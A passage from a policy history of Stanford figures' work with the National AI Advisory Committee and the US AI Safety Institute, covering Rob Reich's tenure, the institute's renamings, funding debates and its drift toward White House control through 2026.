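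OMB had required real-world testing before the subcommittee produced its first draft, and the members presented their checklist as a way to carry out that rule. NAIAC's additions were the checklist, mandatory publication, and federal money and research help for state and local police.

### Advice to the AI Safety Institute

Ho's working group also wrote about the new US AI Safety Institute (AISI). After two public panels with outside experts in March 2024, all six members contributed to NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024), published that May, a month after Rob Reich joined AISI. They recommended that AISI take a broad view of safety, covering present harms such as discrimination as well as possible catastrophes, and simple automated decision systems as well as the most advanced models. They also wanted it to study how people and organizations use AI, in addition to testing the models.

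Their main evidence was that 86 percent of existing evaluations of generative AI looked only at what a system could do, not at its interactions with people or its effects on society. They also reported that safety work made up 2 percent of AI research worldwide, and described the evidence for catastrophic risks as "for now, largely speculative".

A new institute that tries to cover everything from biased software to biological weapons may do little of it well. NAIAC did not rank these risks. It asked for "substantial funding" for AISI and several research agencies, which would have eased the problem if Congress had provided it.

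The group cited two papers by Stanford's Rishi Bommasani and colleagues on the risks of openly available models, but Stanford was one of many influences. The group's concern with organizations and social effects fits Haven's organization, Data & Society, at least as well as it fits Stanford, and a Data & Society researcher was among the 15 experts the group thanked.

### NAIAC since January 2025

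On January 28, 2025, eight days after President Trump returned to office, NAIAC held its last known vote, approving a draft report to his administration. The law firm Akin Gump summarized the draft in *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). The members proposed ten areas for action, including workforce training, AI in schools and a fully staffed National AI Initiative Office, and again asked for more money for AISI.

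NAIAC still exists in law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which provides its staff support, was inviting nominations in July 2026, and members may have to advise on Trump's AI Action Plan. But NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page listed no upcoming meetings and gave an email contact for the names of current members. The law calls for a report at least every three years. The first came out in May 2023, so another was due by May 2026, but NIST's public archive of NAIAC's work stops in January 2025.

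Ho's listed term ended in April 2025, as did those of the other remaining original members. The Secretary could have reappointed him, but no published list shows whether he or she did. The U.S. Department of Commerce added four members in September 2024, none from Stanford, and their terms run until September 2027 unless the Secretary has ended them early.

Current federal guidance still covers some of the subjects NAIAC worked on. Police1, a news site for police officers, says two White House memoranda, M-25-21 and M-25-22, set requirements for testing AI and include provisions for monitoring vendors. This overlap is weak evidence of NAIAC's influence, because OMB's testing rule was older than the committee's checklist and agencies had ways of monitoring contractors long before they bought AI. Adoption of a more distinctive proposal, such as yearly counts of facial recognition searches,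 would be stronger evidence.

### The route open to anyone

In March 2025, with about a month left in Ho's listed term, HAI, RegLab and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which studies large AI models, sent a joint response to the administration's request for public suggestions on its AI Action Plan.

In Stanford HAI (2025), three Stanford groups asked the government to keep powerful AI models openly available, fund the NAIRR, have developers disclose more about their systems and report harmful incidents, and legally protect outside researchers who test AI for dangers. They cited a November 2023 NAIAC recommendation in support of incident reporting. They also used the compliance study, this time to argue that the administration should keep Chief AI Officers and give them more authority. Two months earlier, Trump had revoked the order requiring these officers. The same three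 groups had stopped updating Stanford HAI's public tracker of how agencies were carrying out the order.

The AI Action Plan supported the NAIRR that July, but stopped short of the full funding Stanford had asked for. It would be hard to credit even this partial support to the response, because the NAIRR had so many other backers by then.

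## Rob Reich at the US AI Safety Institute, April 2024 to January 2025, and what followed

Rob Reich, a political philosopher and an associate director of HAI, joined the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in April 2024. Unlike Li and Ho, who had kept their Stanford jobs and attended committee meetings, Reich worked for the government full-time. AISI was so new and small that one person could plausibly have made a difference there.

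### An institute without a founding law

AISI grew out of a 2023 agreement between the Biden White House and the leading AI companies. The companies agreed to let the government test their newest models before release, mainly for national security risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The government then needed people to design and run the tests. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute at an international summit in England that autumn, just after President Biden's executive order on AI, and the Commerce Department set it up inside NIST.

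Congress never passed a law establishing AISI, but its March 2024 spending package provided up to $10 million for the institute within NIST's budget, as Senator Chuck Schumer announced at the time. The main first-hand account of this period is Reich's *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), a talk he gave to AI safety researchers two months after he left. He said incorrectly that Congress had never funded the institute, and he said that the department paid for the staff out of "couch change" left in its budget. The talk is one participant's view, and Reich got other details wrong, such as calling Paul Christiano the chief technology officer when his title was head of AI safety.

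AISI had no power to compel companies. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024) that it tested models, wrote guidance and did research, but did not regulate. Biden's order contained one binding demand, that developers report to the government on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A different part of the Commerce Department was in charge of that rule and was still writing it in July 2024.

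Reich took no part in the 2023 negotiations, but he doubted the companies had needed much persuading. Outside tests let a company say it was not simply judging its own work, and might reduce its liability if something went wrong. This incentive also worried him, because people might mistake a few narrow tests for government approval of the whole product. AISI's staff were "always at pains" to say that they did not certify models as safe.

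### A senior advisor who cost nothing

The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists Reich as one of five new leaders. Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback, would design and run tests of the most advanced AI models. Adam Russell of the University of Southern California became chief vision officer. Mara Quintero Campbell, from elsewhere in the Commerce Department, became acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, and Mark Latonero, from the White House, took charge of international work. Kelly and the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, had held their posts since February.

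The department assigned Reich to advise the institute and lead its contact with civil society, meaning nonprofits, universities, professional associations and interest groups. He told an audience in 2025 that he had no technical training. Christiano and the technical staff deserve the credit for AISI's tests.

Reich said one of his chief qualifications was that he "didn't cost the government anything". Stanford lent him to AISI and paid for him, and he used his sabbatical for the job. The university's Scholars in Service program covered part of the leave, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* (2024).

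The loan made sense for an office that had 20 to 25 people in the summer of 2024 and at most $10 million from Congress that year. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly at CSIS, estimated that Britain's AI safety institute had about $65 million a year. But an agency that depends on free staff will tend to get them from institutions rich enough to lend them. Stanford can pay a professor to work in Washington for nine months, but most of the civil society groups Reich was supposed to consult could not. Reich found it strange that US law lets outside organizations pay for full-time government employees.

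### What AISI worked on

Reich divided the institute's work into three parts. The first was to make AI testing more scientific. He gave the example of red teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. Each company had invented its own version, so nobody could repeat another company's tests or compare the results. The second was for the institute to write and run its own tests, under detailed agreements with companies about access to the models and who would see the findings. The third was to spread good methods in the United States and abroad.

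In July 2024 AISI published draft guidance on preventing the deliberate misuse of advanced models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, and gave the public 45 days to comment. Stanford HAI's *Regulation, Policy, Governance* page lists a September 2024 response from Ho and four other Stanford researchers. Ho and Reich were both HAI associate directors, and Reich was working at AISI at the time. Anyone could comment, though, so the Stanford researchers did not need Reich's position there to submit their response.

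Ho's committee, NAIAC, had urged AISI that May not to neglect present harms such as discrimination. Kelly in effect answered that regulators already had the authority to deal with AI in lending and hiring, and that AISI would concentrate on the most advanced models. When Reich started, he included bias among the things AISI might test for, but by March 2025 he described its focus as relatively narrow and centered on national security. NAIAC's advice seems to have had little effect on AISI's priorities.

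### Civil society and the consortium

Reich told Stanford Impact Labs in 2024 that AISI should hear from more than companies and technical experts, because most of the experts worked for the companies. AISI already had a way to do this through a consortium it launched in February 2024, before he arrived, with more than 200 organizations, including universities, unions and nonprofits, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. By July the consortium had 280 members, and Kelly had just set up task forces within it on subjects such as biosecurity and safeguards.

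It is hard to find anything that Reich's own civil society work produced. In his 2025 talk, he mentioned no meeting, report or policy change that came from it, and he said that spreading AI safety practices had meant, in practical terms, helping to launch an international network of governments. Conversations with nonprofits may have improved some drafts without any public record, but there is too little evidence to call this part of the job a success.

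HAI's part in the consortium is also unclear. Reich, Kelly and FedScoop all described the members by type and did not name HAI. Even if HAI belonged, it was one of 280 members, and Reich's position inside the institute would have mattered more.

### The international network and the question of China

Governments had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to connect their new AI safety institutes. Kelly wanted the network to bring technical staff together to share research, agree on testing methods and perhaps test some openly available models jointly. If countries measured risk the same way, a company would not need different tests for each market, even where governments disagreed about how much risk to accept.

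The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024, shortly after Donald Trump won the presidential election. It had ten government members, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. Reich helped with the launch, although international work was formally Latonero's responsibility.

China was not a member of the network. Reich described a choice between two kinds of network. One based on democracy and human rights would consist of allies and exclude China, while one based on science would be open to any government willing to share its methods, since every country has an interest in understanding the gravest risks. The founders could also leave the basis vague and decide later.

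Speaking for himself, Reich favored public scientific bodies with some protection from party politics and from rivalry between countries, and gave the Federal Reserve as an example. The comparison is awkward for AISI because, unlike the Federal Reserve, it had no founding law or income of its own, and a new administration could change its mission without asking Congress.

### Professional norms and the gene-editing comparison

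Reich hoped to use AISI as a "bully pulpit" for the idea, which he had brought from Stanford, that governing AI takes professional norms as well as law. His example was watermarking, the hidden marking of AI-made content. Congress could require it in a sentence, but legislators lack the expertise to write the technical standard, and without a standard nobody could enforce the law. Experts in the field have to develop such standards and come to see them as part of doing the job properly. Reich thought AI researchers were far behind doctors and lawyers in developing professional norms, partly because their field is so young.

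He made the point with a story about CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for it, dreamed that Hitler had taken an interest in her discovery. She called other leading researchers together, and they publicly asked scientists not to use the tool on human embryos until society had discussed it. A Chinese scientist who had trained at Stanford later used it to produce twins resistant to HIV. By Reich's account, conferences and journals then excluded the scientist. The Chinese government also imprisoned him, for what Reich called separate reasons. Reich often asks audiences to name an AI developer who broke a professional norm, but no law, and whose career suffered for it, and he said no one had yet given him an answer.

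The comparison shows that a profession can punish its members, but the norm did not prevent the experiment. Such a norm may also work less well for AI, because a biologist's career depends on journals and conferences, while a company can train and sell a model without publishing anything. A member of Reich's audience raised a similar objection, that no professional body could stop a startup from building something dangerous.

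As a remedy, Reich proposed changing the societies behind the big AI conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, where researchers make their reputations. He said that fewer than 10 percent of recent NeurIPS papers mentioned safety or security in their abstracts, and he encouraged safety researchers to run for the boards. This could also influence company researchers, many of whom care about their standing at these conferences, but it would do little to stop an executive who has decided to release a model. AISI could not have made the change itself, and Reich thought it would be a mistake for a government department to try.

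### Reich's forecast

Reich left on January 17, 2025, three days before Trump's inauguration. He had seriously considered staying, but AISI's future was uncertain and he wanted to spend the rest of his sabbatical on his own projects.

In March he was cautiously optimistic about the institute. Kelly had left, but as far as he knew most of the staff were still there and no company had withdrawn from testing. He expected the work to continue because the new administration had as much reason as the old one to worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks. His main fear was that mass firings of recently hired federal employees would gut the institute by accident.

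Reich also had a theory of why national security had become the focus. He thought early campaigners had failed to persuade officials by talking about human extinction, and did better once they spoke of catastrophic risk and demonstrated how a model might help someone make a biological weapon. Reich did not endorse this strategy, but if he was right, the same argument had a fair chance of persuading Trump's officials.

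### New names and a changed mission

In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mission was to be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI, according to Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* page. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the center's focus on security and model testing but urged lawmakers to give it enough money and authority.

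A March 2026 presentation from NIST (2026) lists five priorities for CAISI:

- spreading AI through the US economy
- shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- helping users deploy American AI securely
- protecting American AI from adversaries

The list still includes security, as Reich predicted, but not civil society, his own area. The international goal has also changed, from developing a shared science to winning users for American products.

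The institute's name changed a second time, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the administration decided to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly the same as before, with "SI" in place of "AI".

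The center has expanded its testing, which is the best evidence for Reich's forecast. In 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The center had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions.

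The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. CAISI has a role in this testing, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). While the framework remains secret, outsiders cannot check how much access the companies give or what happens when a model does badly.

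### Money and a place in law

The center has new names and does wider testing, but Congress has not increased its funding. It was allotted up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as AISI in fiscal 2024 and about an eighth of what Britain spends on its counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the center in law and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. It would also rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient", Roll Call reported. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could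 hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, favored more than $20 million but did not want the figure to endanger the bill.

The $100 million is still proposed in Obernolte's broader draft bill, written with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would authorize that amount each year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

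OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which fits Reich's view that the companies benefit from outside testing. The request is also a reason to take his worry about certification seriously, because results from a better-known tester would be more useful in a company's marketing.

### Closer to the White House

The administration hired a director for the center in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

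In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

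Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that embarrass it or the technology industry. Others argue that being near the President could bring the center more influence and money. The center has given the critics some reason to worry by no longer publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. The center still publishes guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI.

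Reich was therefore right that the testing would outlast the Biden administration, probably in part for the reason he gave. But he had also wanted a public scientific body that shared its methods openly and kept some distance from politics, and the center has moved away from that. The focus on national security may also have contributed to that change, since it gives officials a ready argument for secrecy and White House control.

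### Back at Stanford

Reich has continued to work on AI governance at HAI. In September 2026 he joined the Stanford computer scientist Diyi Yang and the physicist Surya Ganguli for "Can AI Be Slowed Down?", a discussion that HAI published. The topics HAI lists for the discussion include independent evaluation, self-improving AI systems, and whether a kill switch would make advanced AI safer.

The same month, Reich and Deirdre Mulligan of UC Berkeley gave California's technology department recommendations for carrying out the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, the state law that followed the report Li had helped lead. The law places binding duties on AI developers, something AISI never had the power to do.
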